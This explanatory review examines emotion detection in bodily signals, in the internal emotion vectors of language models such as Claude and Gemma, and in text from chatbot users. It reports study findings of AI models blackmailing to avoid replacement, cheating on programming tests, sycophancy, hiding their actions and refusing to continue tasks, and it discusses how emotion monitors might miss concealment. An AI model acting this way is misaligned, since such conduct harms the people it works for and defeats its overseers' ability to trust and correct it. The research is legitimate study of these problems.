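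The missing data are a more serious limitation. Most studies recorded fewer than half of the measures, so more than half of the values were missing. Siegel and colleagues filled them in with the kind of algorithm that film services use to predict missing ratings from the few they have. Where few studies had measured two bodily changes together, the algorithm had little data for estimating how they combine. The classifier may also have learned which measures researchers choose for each emotion, since psychologists who study anger are especially likely to measure blood pressure. When Siegel and colleagues removed several measures in turn and retrained the classifier, overall accuracy fell, but anger remained among the best-recognised categories. Blood pressure alone therefore does not explain the result.

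### Recording individuals

One response is to study individuals and record several signals from each. Several such experiments have distinguished emotions better than chance. But the patterns sometimes differ between experiments, as they did in the two that used the same music and films, and a pattern that works in only one laboratory is of little use to a developer.

Another reply is that most experiments average the body's activity over a whole film clip, while many theorists think an emotion lasts only seconds. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues (2022) showed 45 healthy older adults five clips of about 90 seconds, chosen to evoke awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love. They recorded eight signals from the heart, lungs and skin every second. An algorithm then grouped the seconds into five bodily states, without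 data on which clip was playing.

In the data averaged across participants, the states matched the clips closely. All of the awe clip and 92% of the sadness clip fell into their matching states. The match was much weaker in individuals. On average, participants spent 43% of the awe clip and 45% of the amusement clip in the matching state, but only 30% of the sadness clip, 28% of the disgust clip and 24% of the clip about love. An even spread over five states would give 20%. Someone who used these states to guess which clip a participant was watching would be right about a third of the time for any one second of recording.

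The experiment is evidence that people's bodies respond in partly similar ways to the same film. It is weaker evidence about emotions, because each emotion had only one clip and everyone watched the clips in the same order. The state that was common during the awe clip might be due to awe, to watching landscapes or to being at the start of a session. Neighbouring seconds of a recording also tend to be similar, which alone would help five clips fall into five groups. Pasquini and colleagues checked that brightness, contrast and sound did not explain the states, and they think it unlikely that they found the single signature of each emotion. The time people spent in a state was unrelated to how strongly they reported feeling the emotion, though the three-point rating scale may have been too crude to show a relationship.

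Before the clips, participants also sat quietly for two minutes, looking at a black X on a white screen. During this time, about 28% of their seconds resembled one of the five states, including 6.5% that resembled the amusement state. These might have been brief moments of real amusement, but a detector that treated them as amusement would be reporting it when participants were being shown nothing amusing.

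In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023) studied how closely bodily reactions match what people say they feel. They showed 56 photographs to 51 people while recording heart rate, sweat-gland activity and pupil width. After each photograph, participants rated how positive or negative they felt and how intense the reaction was. Two dimensions accounted for just over half of the variation in the ratings and bodily measurements. Both ratings and bodily signals contributed to the first dimension, which is evidence that the two are partly linked. The second consisted almost entirely (99%) of bodily activity that was not reflected in the ratings. Cuve and colleagues suggest that much of this activity is the orienting response, the body's general reaction to anything new or important.

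The three signals were not interchangeable. Researchers use both wide pupils and sweating as signs of arousal, but neither predicted the other from one photograph to the next. Pupil width followed reported arousal more closely when people felt positive, and sweating followed it more closely when they felt negative. Some participants showed the reverse pattern for pupils, so a detector based on the group pattern would give misleading results for them.

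Cuve and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell whether a photograph was negative, neutral or positive. It was right on 50% of the test data, compared with 33% by chance. Its inputs were the two dimensions, one of which already included the participants' own ratings. The purely bodily dimension did not improve its accuracy. The result supports the idea that feelings and bodily activity share some structure, but a sensor without the ratings could not be expected to do as well.

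### Faces and brain scans

Many commercial emotion detectors use cameras, so evidence about faces matters more for them than evidence about pulses. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on the six emotions that Ekman regarded as basic. It found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But the expressions for each emotion vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and a scowl often means something other than anger. *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) reported more consistency. It used a neural network to identify 16 types of expression in six million videos from 144 countries. Each type was associated with particular contexts, and these associations were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world.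 This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. However, the network had learned from people's judgements of faces, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt, so an expression could be associated with the same contexts worldwide and still be a poor guide to what a particular person feels.

Researchers disagree about brain scans too. Some have trained classifiers to distinguish emotions by their patterns of brain activity, and they regard those patterns as the emotions' signatures. Siegel and colleagues reply that the details of the patterns differ from study to study, and that nobody has found a signature in single neurons, brain regions or networks. Members of their group also simulated brain maps and found that a classifier can sort emotions that have no signature, as in the example of heart rate and skin temperature. The simulation does not rule out signatures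 in real brains. The summary by Siegel and colleagues also comes from one side of the dispute, and the researchers they criticise interpret their own results differently.

### Wearables in daily life

Emotions induced in a laboratory are mild, but a watch can record people during real quarrels and bereavements. Many consumer watches turn heart rate and its variability into a stress score. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) compared such scores with wearers' own reports. Nearly 800 students wore a Garmin watch for three months and answered questions about their feelings several times a day. The watch's stress score had almost no relation to the stress that students reported, although its sleep measurements matched their reports better.

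The watch may be responding to real strain on the body that the students did not notice, or to excitement, coffee or climbing stairs. Either way, a score unrelated to whether people feel stressed cannot be used to decide who needs help, even if it accurately measures something else.

Hoemann and colleagues used motion sensors, which should have ruled out changes in heart activity caused by climbing stairs. But participants' ratings of their feelings matched the patterns of heart activity no better than the words they used to describe them. Ratings of pleasantness differed significantly between patterns in only two of the 46 people, and ratings of arousal in only four. At the threshold the study used, chance alone would produce about two for each rating. Whether someone was sitting, standing or lying down distinguished the patterns better than how they felt.

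The study is better evidence about ordinary weekdays than about crises. Its participants were mostly students, often in class or at a desk, and may have had few moments of strong emotion. The study also did not prompt anyone who had just been moving, which would rule out much of the anger that involves pacing or slamming doors.

### New people and personal detectors

A developer can test a detector on new recordings of the people it was trained on, or on new people. The second test is much closer to how a product is used once it is sold, and there is reason to expect worse results from it. In the fear experiments that Siegel and colleagues pooled, heart rate hardly changed on average in student samples but rose clearly in samples from the wider community. A detector trained on students could therefore learn to give heart rate little weight as a sign of fear, while one trained on the wider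 community might rely on a rise that many frightened students don't show.

Adjusting for each person's normal range would help, but laboratory methods for doing this can be unrealistic. Pasquini and colleagues standardised each signal against the participant's recordings from the entire session. A watch has no such recordings on its first day, and by the time it has collected them, the wearer's normal range may have changed because of a new job or an illness.

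Some bodily patterns recur across people. Hoemann and colleagues found 44 broad patterns of heart activity that occurred at least twice across their participants, and these accounted for two-thirds of all the patterns they identified. But the emotional meaning of these patterns was not consistent. The most common pattern, in which the heart slowed and pumped more blood, went with the words "happy", "calm", "annoyed" and "bored".

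The obvious remedy is to train a separate detector for each person. Both supporters and critics of the population view can take this idea seriously, since one person's body might respond consistently during anger even if people share no common pattern. Siegel and colleagues themselves suggest that machine learning might identify emotion categories within individuals. Hoemann and colleagues' results are discouraging, but they don't test the idea directly, because their algorithm grouped each person's heart patterns without using the emotion words. The researchers compared the groups with the words afterwards. An algorithm trained on the words could have looked for weaker differences, such as a slight change in blood flow that was more common when one participant felt angry.

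Training a personal detector takes a lot of time and data. Hoemann and colleagues' participants came to the laboratory every day to be fitted with sensors, and the analysis required at least 70 clean recordings with a self-report for each. Rare states are the hardest to cover. A safety team would most want to detect moments of acute distress, but a person who has them twice a year would provide almost no examples.

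Such a detector would learn to predict what the wearer would say, because its labels would be the wearer's own reports. Those predictions could be useful when the wearer is too busy to answer, or asleep. But they would not provide an independent check on the labels, which was the original appeal of bodily signatures. If the detector indicated anger and the wearer denied it, the developer's only reason to trust the detector would be its past agreement with the wearer's reports.

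### What is settled and what is not

Emotions change the body, and a group of frightened people will on average differ physically from the same people at rest. But it is fairly safe to conclude that nobody has found a pattern in the heart, lungs or skin that identifies anger or fear in a stranger, across situations, without other information. The evidence for this does not depend on Barrett's theory. Even researchers who report distinct patterns usually tie them to subtypes of emotion or particular films.

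Why the patterns vary so much is still unknown, and pooling more studies of the same kind will not explain it. Extending Pasquini and colleagues' design could help answer part of the question. Experimenters could show each participant many different clips for the same emotion, in random order and on several days, and then test a classifier on clips and people that were not in its training data. If it still recognised sadness, the pattern would probably reflect sadness rather than one film about a mother in a hospital. If it worked only on people from the training data, that would favour personal detectors. If it worked only on clips from the training data, that would undermine some of the best recent evidence for signatures.

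For now, a developer who wants to detect distress has more reason to treat a bodily signal as evidence than as proof. In the laboratory, wide pupils and sweating are weakly related to how intensely people react, but people can react intensely with delight as well as distress. To tell the two apart, the detector would need information about what had happened to the person.

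## Emotion representations inside language models

Researchers can record many signals at once inside a language model and rerun the same response with one signal altered. When they study emotion in the body, they can record only a few signals at a time, and they cannot replay someone's anger with one of them changed. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, by the Stanford neuroscience group Luo Lab, explains that researchers can concentrate on analysis because every component of a model is open to inspection. The group considers it debatable whether researchers can learn anything about brains from the results.

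A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. An emotion concept has a signature in the model if some pattern in the activations reliably accompanies it and is absent otherwise. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the most extensive study of whether such signatures exist, using the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for emotion vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to emotion concepts.

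### Building an emotion vector

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B and describes each step. The Anthropic team began with 171 English emotion words. For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all, under instructions not to use the word itself. The team then fed the stories to the model and averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion *e* is a difference of averages:

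vector(*e*) = average activation over stories about *e* − average activation over all 171 emotions

The last step removes variation unrelated to emotion. The team recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions that together explained half the variance, and subtracted those directions from every vector. To score new text, researchers measure how far its activations point along the vector.

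The first subtraction removes whatever all the emotional stories have in common, so a "desperate" vector mainly captures how desperation differs from other emotions, rather than how it differs from having no emotion. The procedure also produces a vector for any word on the list, and a difference between averages is not yet evidence of a signature, as in the earlier example of heart rate and skin temperature.

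The vectors are arranged much as people arrange emotions. The dimension along which they differ most correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, and the next at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Hollowell found similar correlations in Gemma, 0.72 and 0.67, but does not count the arousal dimension as replicated because it appeared only with the full set of 171 emotions and in later layers. Some of the structure comes from vocabulary alone. Gemma's token embeddings, which represent each token before any layer has processed its context, already correlate at 0.48 with pleasantness.

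### Tests on Claude

A vector that responded only to emotional words would be of little use. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its study, describes several tests of whether emotion vectors respond to more than such words. In one test, the team used scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, and the corresponding vectors were active where a person might be expected to feel that emotion. In another, a user reported taking some Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector became less active. Since only the number in the message changed, the vectors must have responded to what the dose meant.

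The scenario test did not transfer easily to Gemma. Under Hollowell's first scoring rule, the most active vector was the right one in none of the 12 scenarios. Some vectors gave higher readings than others on everything. After a correction for this, the right emotion was among the top 15 in all 12 scenarios. Hollowell introduced the correction after seeing the failure, however, and treats the result only as a clue. The readings also came from the end of the user's message, a weaker position than the start of the assistant's turn. A developer who compared uncorrected readings for "sad" and "afraid" could likewise pick the wrong emotion.

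The Anthropic team also asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The strength of the model's preference for an activity correlated at 0.71 with activation of the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with activation of the "hostile" vector. The team then steered the model by adding one of 35 vectors to its activations while it read an option. Steering shifted the model's preference for that option, and vectors for pleasant emotions raised it.

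Pleasantness mattered much less in a later test, reported in Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. The test used 3,600 tasks, most based on everyday use. In all four models tested, preference correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43), while its correlation with pleasantness ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. "Alarmed" and "enraged" were among the vectors most active on tasks that some models preferred. The earlier correlations may be due in large part to a list that contrasted kindness with fraud.

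### Blackmail and cheating

In one of the Anthropic team's experiments, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs, though the released version rarely does. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering with "anger" also raised it, but under strong steering the model instead exposed the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage.

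The team also gave the model programming tasks with tests it could pass only by cheating. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failure, peaked as the model's reasoning turned to cheating, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests. Here too, steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it. The study also found effects on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

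The emotion did not always show in the text. When the team reduced "calm", the model wrote outbursts in capitals and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical. The best argument for reading activations is that a detector that read only the model's words would have missed those cases.

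Steering is stronger evidence than correlation, but it needs a control because any large disturbance to a model can change its behavior. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, shifted activations along a line between joy and anger. Three raters who did not know which text was which agreed that the tone had changed as intended, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity.

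In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the part of two small Qwen models' activations that lay along eight emotion directions and measured how much worse the models became at telling positive from negative text. They compared this loss with the loss from removing random directions, adjusted so that both removals changed the activations by about the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random directions did in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger. On film reviews the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Emotion directions therefore affect how these models classify some text, but most of what they contribute to the task may be available elsewhere in the activations.

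### Consistency and specificity

Anthropic checked the vectors on a large collection of documents and found that each was most active on passages that fit its emotion. This check mainly tests specificity. It starts from the highest readings, so it does not show how many desperate passages the "desperate" vector missed and therefore cannot test consistency.

Hollowell's results for specificity are mixed. The Gemma vectors detected emotional passages well, but most of the strongest readings for "desperate" and "surprised" fell on text with no relevant emotion, and one patent for a combustion engine ranked highly for both. For 52.6% of the vectors, the single strongest reading fell on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a word such as "the", compared with 66% for random directions. Closely related emotions were also hard to tell apart by their highest-scoring passages. "Frightened"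 and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20, as expected for near-synonyms, but the top 20 passages for each of 16 fear vectors, 320 in total, included only 72 distinct passages.

The vectors do worst on distress. Working with Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell measured how far each vector's activation on its own stories exceeded its activation on ordinary text, in standard deviations of the ordinary text. The median was 2.08 and "playful" reached 3.86, but "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt" were all below 1.2. If readings on ordinary text followed a bell curve, a threshold that caught half of the "upset" stories would also flag more than 11% of ordinary text, compared with less than 0.01% for "playful". Hollowell attributes the weak results to generic distress language being common in ordinary writing. Gemma 2 27B is a base model with no training as an assistant, so these figures may not hold for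 Claude, but they are worth checking before building a distress monitor.

### English words and passing emotions

The procedure builds each vector from stories about one of 171 emotion words chosen in advance, so it produces no vector for a state that no English emotion word describes. The words, the stories and the human ratings are all in English, and Hollowell notes that they reflect one culture's way of dividing up emotions. Claude wrote the stories, and they may favour stereotyped displays of emotion. A "guilty" vector built from such stories might detect guilt poorly in people or cultures that express it differently.

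Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that because people describe situations in emotional language, a vector built from stories about desperate characters might track a situation, such as having few options left and no way forward, rather than an emotion. Peiris points to an episode in the Mythos Preview system card in which the model tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved. The "desperate" vector rose, fell when the model settled for a trivial case, and gave way to "hopeful" and "satisfied" as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks the vectors followed the model's progress through the task, and finds satisfaction with a wrong answer odd if the vectors represent emotions. But it isn't very odd, since people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

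A better argument is that the emotion vectors may miss concealment. The system card also describes episodes in which the model hid what it had done. Its analysis of those episodes used other tools, which found internal features for concealment and strategic manipulation, but it does not report emotion readings. Peiris proposes taking those readings. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor built on emotions would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour. The test would take little effort, and either result would be informative. The situational theory needs to be stated more strictly, though, because a critic can describe almost any episode afterwards as a situation that called for what the model did.

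Anthropic also found that the vectors are mostly local, meaning that they track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, not a lasting state of the assistant. In the blackmail experiment, the "desperate" vector became active first when the model read the executive's pleas for secrecy, and only later when it reasoned about its own replacement. A monitor that ignored whose words the model was processing would have attributed the executive's desperation to the assistant. Restricting the monitor to the assistant's own words helps, but if Claude writes a story, the readings reflect the character's emotions.

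Hollowell recounts that the team also looked for a more lasting emotional state by training a separate classifier to recognise a character's ongoing emotions. On natural documents, its scores were very low, and the passages it scored highest had little discernible emotional content. The team took this as a sign that the classifier had learned quirks of its training data. A lasting state could still exist in a form these methods cannot find.

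### Representing, driving and feeling

People who speak of emotions in a language model may be making any of three claims. The first is that the model represents an emotion concept, so that its activations carry information about, say, desperation. The tests with implied emotions and changing doses support this well, though Peiris questions whether the concept is an emotion or a situation. The second is that the representation drives behaviour. Steering supports this for Sonnet 4.5, though a situation that correlates with desperation could produce the same results. Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that are modelled on human emotion and driven by such representations. The third claim is that the model feels something, which none of these experiments tests.

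What a developer must show about an emotion reading depends on how it will be used. A reading can warn of cheating if it rises beforehand and stays low otherwise, even if it doesn't cause the cheating. Anthropic proposes this use and argues that a general sign of desperation might catch problems missing from any list of specific bad behaviours. A developer who wants to prevent cheating by calming the model must show that what the reading measures causes cheating. A developer who wants to protect the model from suffering needs some reason to link the readings to feeling. Anthropic says in the system card that it does not treat them as evidence for or against subjective experience.

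### How Anthropic monitors apparent distress

The system card defines "apparent affect" as the valence and intensity of behaviour and expressions that would be associated with emotional states in humans. A model that writes frustrated-sounding text after failing a task therefore shows negative apparent affect, whether or not it feels anything. This lets a developer count cases without settling that question. But because the definition relies on human emotion as its standard, it is subject to the same disputes about which human behaviour expresses which emotion.

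Anthropic used language models to classify apparent affect in transcripts. In deployment, negative affect appeared in 1–2% of cases, almost always when the model was failing a task, and often while a user criticised it. Users noticed that some instances of Mythos Preview gave up on tasks, said they did not wish to continue, and kept refusing, but the monitors missed this. It is unclear whether this behaviour was distress. A welfare team would still want to know about it, but there was no obvious reason for a classifier built to detect emotional expression to flag it.

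The company also had a language model rate the emotion in Mythos Preview's answers about its own circumstances, then compared those ratings with the emotion vectors' readings. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46, so even the best-matched measures shared only about a fifth of their variation. In one answer, Mythos Preview described "something that functions like resistance" and said it was not exactly distress. The rating model scored the expression of emotion at 1.2 out of 10, while the vectors for depression-related concepts were two standard deviations above their average. The vectors may have detected something that the wording played down. They may equally have responded to the topic of distress, since they are active when a model describes an emotion as well as when it expresses one. There is no third measure that could show which explanation is correct.

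Readings can also depend on who seems to be asking. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, a June 2026 commentary, the emotion vectors of a later model, Mythos 5, showed more joy and less sadness when the prompt said that Anthropic's welfare team was conducting the interview. A low distress reading from such an interview is therefore weak evidence about distress during ordinary use.

Training could make the readings even less trustworthy. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that a developer who relies on self-reports and emotion representations may end up optimising those measures instead of welfare. Anthropic is also concerned that a model trained not to express negative emotion might keep the underlying representation and learn to hide it. The company has already used signs of negative affect to find and fix badly framed training tasks, which removes a cause of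 those signs. Training directly against the signs could suppress them while leaving the cause in place.

<!-- Note to editor: the researcher's note on S5 says the Sofroniew et al. paper was refused as "not to be used" and leaves the question to you, so I did not draw on S5. The account of that study rests on the other pages; the 0.71 and −0.74 correlations, the 35 vectors and the description of the scenario test come from your brief. Missing as a result: the blackmail and reward-hacking rates under steering, and any figures or direction of effect for sycophancy. If you clear S5, they belong under "Blackmail and cheating". -->

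## Detecting distress in users

Most chatbot companies can judge whether a user is distressed only from the user's words. A smartwatch would add little, since the watch stress scores that Siepe and colleagues studied had almost no relation to the stress students reported. Distress detectors therefore usually work from text, and their developers have to decide what to treat the text as evidence of.

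### Distress and related states

Psychologists generally use "distress" to mean unpleasant feelings that a person is struggling to cope with, often a mixture of anxiety and low spirits. Health surveys commonly measure it with the K6, a questionnaire about how often someone has felt, for example, nervous, hopeless or worthless in the past 30 days.

Sadness is a single emotion, usually about a loss, and people can be sad at a farewell party while coping well. Someone having a panic attack is distressed but may not be sad. Clinicians diagnose mental disorders from written criteria. The main American manual, the DSM-5, does not count an expected response to a bereavement as a disorder, so a widow can be in great distress without having a disorder. A man in a manic episode has a disorder but may feel wonderful.

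Suicide risk is the chance that someone will try to end their life, which most distressed people never do. California's law on companion chatbots, quoted in *Beyond the Flag* (2026), requires operators to measure suicidal ideation, which means thoughts of suicide and is distinct from suicide risk. Emotional reliance is a pattern of use. OpenAI describes the worrying kind as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A man who has dropped his friends for a chatbot could fit that description and yet be quite content for months.

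Delusion can occur without distress, since someone may be calmly certain of having received hidden knowledge. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two of the researchers' colleagues, both with doctoral training in clinical psychology, rated simulated users' messages separately for distress and delusional content.

### An underlying condition

On one account, distress is the visible result of a condition such as depression, much as a fever results from an infection. The condition causes low mood, insomnia and guilt, so clinicians can add up the symptoms to estimate its severity. The label should then record whether the user has the condition. Because the symptoms are roughly interchangeable as indicators, a detector that misses one can rely on others.

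People diagnosed with depression can have very different symptoms. The DSM-5 requires five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, so two patients can both qualify while sharing only one. In *Depression Is Not a Consistent Syndrome* (2015), Eiko Fried and Randolph Nesse counted the symptom combinations among 3,703 outpatients with depression. They separated symptoms that the manual combines, such as sleeping too little and sleeping too much, and found 1,030 different profiles. Of these, 501 occurred in only one patient each, and the most common occurred in just 1.8% of patients. Patients with equally severe depression varied just as much.

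A detector that has learned what a typical depressed person writes would therefore fit very few depressed people. But people with different symptom profiles could still share an underlying condition. One disease can cause different symptoms in different people, and errors in a long questionnaire would produce many unique profiles even if everyone had the same illness. The study is stronger evidence against treating a total score as a full description of someone's state.

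### A network of symptoms

The psychologist Denny Borsboom argues in *A Network Theory of Mental Disorders* (2017) that most mental disorders have no single underlying cause and that their symptoms cause one another. For example, a woman who has lost her job worries and sleeps badly. The poor sleep makes her tired, so she does badly in interviews and worries more. If these connections are strong enough, the cycle can continue even after she finds work. On this account, the disorder is a network of symptoms that keep one another going.

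If distress is a network of symptoms that cause one another, a single label on a message cannot record it. The labels would have to cover individual symptoms over several weeks, and a detector would look for one symptom that regularly follows another. Insomnia could matter more than crying if it keeps the other symptoms going. The network also makes it easier to explain why patients differ, because they can start with different symptoms.

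The network and common-cause theories are hard to test against each other. Statisticians have shown that a network model and a common-cause model can fit the same one-off survey equally well. Repeated measurements, or treatments aimed at one symptom, could help to separate them, but a developer with only labelled transcripts has neither kind of evidence.

### The user's report and the clinician's judgement

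Many researchers treat distress as a feeling that the person is best placed to report, so they take their labels from answers to questionnaires such as the K6. This avoids arguments about hidden causes, but people may conceal what they feel or have no word for it. A K6 score also covers the past 30 days, so it may not match how a user felt during one conversation.

Other researchers rely on a clinician, who in an interview can ask follow-up questions and consider the person's appearance, history and daily life, but who can do none of this when labelling a transcript. But a transcript can contain more than an interview. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. A label based on what she told her therapist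 would have missed the most important evidence.

### Four difficult users

Four kinds of user would receive different labels under these accounts:

| User | Underlying condition | Network of symptoms | User's report | Clinician's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has calmly decided to die | Distressed if an illness lies behind the decision | Depends which symptoms are still active | Not distressed | Needs urgent help |
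| Writes a despairing character | Not distressed | Not distressed | Not distressed | Not distressed, if the clinician knows it is fiction |
| Is elated and has not slept | Ill, if this is mania | Ill, if sleeplessness and elation feed each other | Not distressed | Needs urgent help |
| Expresses distress as bodily pain | Distressed, with pain as a symptom | Distressed, if the network includes pain | Depends whether the question mentions pain | Depends on knowledge of the culture |

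A user at risk of suicide may be calm, which is a good reason to label suicide risk separately instead of stretching the word "distress" to cover it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) uses ten simulated users written by clinicians, who gave each one of four levels of suicide risk and, separately, a level of openness about it. A tester can then check whether a chatbot recognises high risk in someone who says little. The tester knows each simulated user's risk level because the clinicians assigned it, but how that user talks still depends on the clinicians' ideas about people at that level of risk.

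All four accounts agree about the novelist, provided she is not distressed herself, but her character's words may be identical to a sincere message. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) excludes narrative, jokes and figures of speech from its definition of endorsing a delusion. Anthropic's classifier takes the opposite approach to suicide. According to *Protecting the well-being of our users*, it deliberately flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal thoughts. A flag on the novelist would be correct by Anthropic's definition but a false alarm for a detector of sincere statements. One argument for the broader definition is that some people use a story to say what they cannot say directly.

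A detector that looked for unhappy language would miss an elated user. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who, after two nights without sleep, enthusiastically says they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might overlook the danger or take the message as play. A reduced need for sleep is a recognised symptom of mania, but this user would sincerely deny being distressed.

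People who express distress through physical symptoms may never mention a feeling. In the early 1980s the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman studied patients in Hunan, China, whose doctors had diagnosed neurasthenia, a supposed exhaustion of the nerves. The patients complained mainly of physical symptoms, such as headaches, but most met American criteria for depression. McBain and colleagues' classifier scored conversations on how central mental health was, how far the user sought help, how much clinical language appeared and how severe the distress was. A user who wrote only about headaches could score zero on all four. That would be a mistake only if the headaches were a symptom of depression, which can't be determined from a report of pain alone.

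### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI used its taxonomies to estimate the size of three overlapping groups of ChatGPT users. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied these percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, which gave 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

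None of these figures is an estimate of how many users are distressed. The widow, the man with panic attacks and most people with depression would be in none of the three groups. The Australian Psychological Society's headline, *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, gives the number of users who show signs of suicidal planning as the number in distress, which makes distress look much rarer than it is.

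OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its taxonomies and methods improved, but commentators still use them. Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), a summary of an article in the health publication STAT, repeated the psychosis and suicide percentages six months later. McBain and colleagues' 2026 figures are more recent, but they count conversations about mental health in a public collection, so they cannot be used to update OpenAI's weekly user estimates.

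The 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians was about whether the chatbot's replies were desirable, not whether users were in distress. Two clinicians could agree that a user was suicidal and disagree about whether the chatbot should have asked another question before giving a helpline number. OpenAI did not publish how often clinicians agreed about the user's state, which is the figure needed for distress detection.

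### One correct flag in eight

Suppose a detector of suicidal planning has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and that 0.15% of users are true cases. Among a million users, it would flag 1,425 of the 1,500 true cases and 9,985 of the 998,500 other users. Its precision would be about 12.5%, or roughly one correct flag in eight. With 800 million users, it would produce about eight million false alarms a week.

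The same errors would inflate an estimate of prevalence based on counting flags. The detector flags 1.14% of users, more than seven times the true share. To make half its flags correct without losing sensitivity, the developer would have to raise specificity to about 99.86%. OpenAI has not published the sensitivity or specificity behind its estimates, so outsiders cannot tell how much such errors affect them.

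A detector's specificity also depends on whether it is measured per user or per conversation. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and the company flags a user whenever it flags any of that user's conversations. If the errors are independent, someone who has ten harmless conversations in a week has a 9.6% chance of being wrongly flagged. In practice, errors will tend to fall on the same users, such as novelists, so fewer people will be flagged than if the errors were independent, but some of them will be flagged repeatedly.

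Widening the definition can make the detector look much better. The table shows results for 100,000 conversations at the same sensitivity and specificity, using the shares of conversations that McBain and colleagues found to meet their narrow definition (a real person seeks help) and their broad one (mental health comes up).

| Definition | True cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
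|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 210 | 200 | 10 | 998 | 17% |
| Broad | 4,900 | 4,655 | 245 | 951 | 83% |

The detector has not improved. Most of its former false alarms may now count as correct because the definition has changed, and it misses far more cases in total. The 83% is also of little use to someone looking for people who want help. If the detector catches these people as often as it catches other true cases, they make up only about one in 28 of its flags under the broad definition. Specificity would probably fall too, because "mental health comes up" is a vague criterion. A claim about precision therefore means little without the definition used.

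Predicting suicide itself is harder still. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes an earlier analysis of 17 machine-learning models that predicted deaths by suicide. Most separated higher-risk from lower-risk people well, but no more than 1% of their positive predictions were correct. For established clinical scales, the share was as low as 5.5%. A detector of suicidal statements has an easier task because it only has to recognize what is in the text, so its output should not be read as a forecast of who will die.

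### Classifiers compared with users' own reports

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab compared automatic flags with what users said about themselves. They had a language model answer 25 questions about conversations. Five covered broad themes such as loneliness, vulnerability and dependence, and the other 20 covered particular cues, such as a user expressing affection or the assistant using a pet name. They applied the questions to more than three million conversations without any person reading the text.

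Among about 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode who answered a survey and held most of their conversations in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, and more of their conversations contained affection or requests for support. This is some evidence that the classifiers respond to a real difference between users. But considering a chatbot a friend is not the same as being distressed, and people chose whether to answer the survey.

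The team also ran a 28-day experiment that 981 people completed. Participants who were lonelier at the start later showed more emotional cues in their conversations. But the classifiers also flagged participants more often if they had been randomly assigned to discuss personal subjects, such as a treasured memory, than if they could talk about anything. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the personal group reported more loneliness but less emotional dependence and less problematic use, though these differences faded among people who used it for longer. Treating emotional conversation as a sign of dependence would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

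The experiment also analyzed the chatbot's messages separately from the users'. The chatbot used more emotional cues when its voice had an engaging personality than with a neutral voice, but the users did not. A detector that read only the chatbot's messages would have recorded a change that did not appear in the users' messages.

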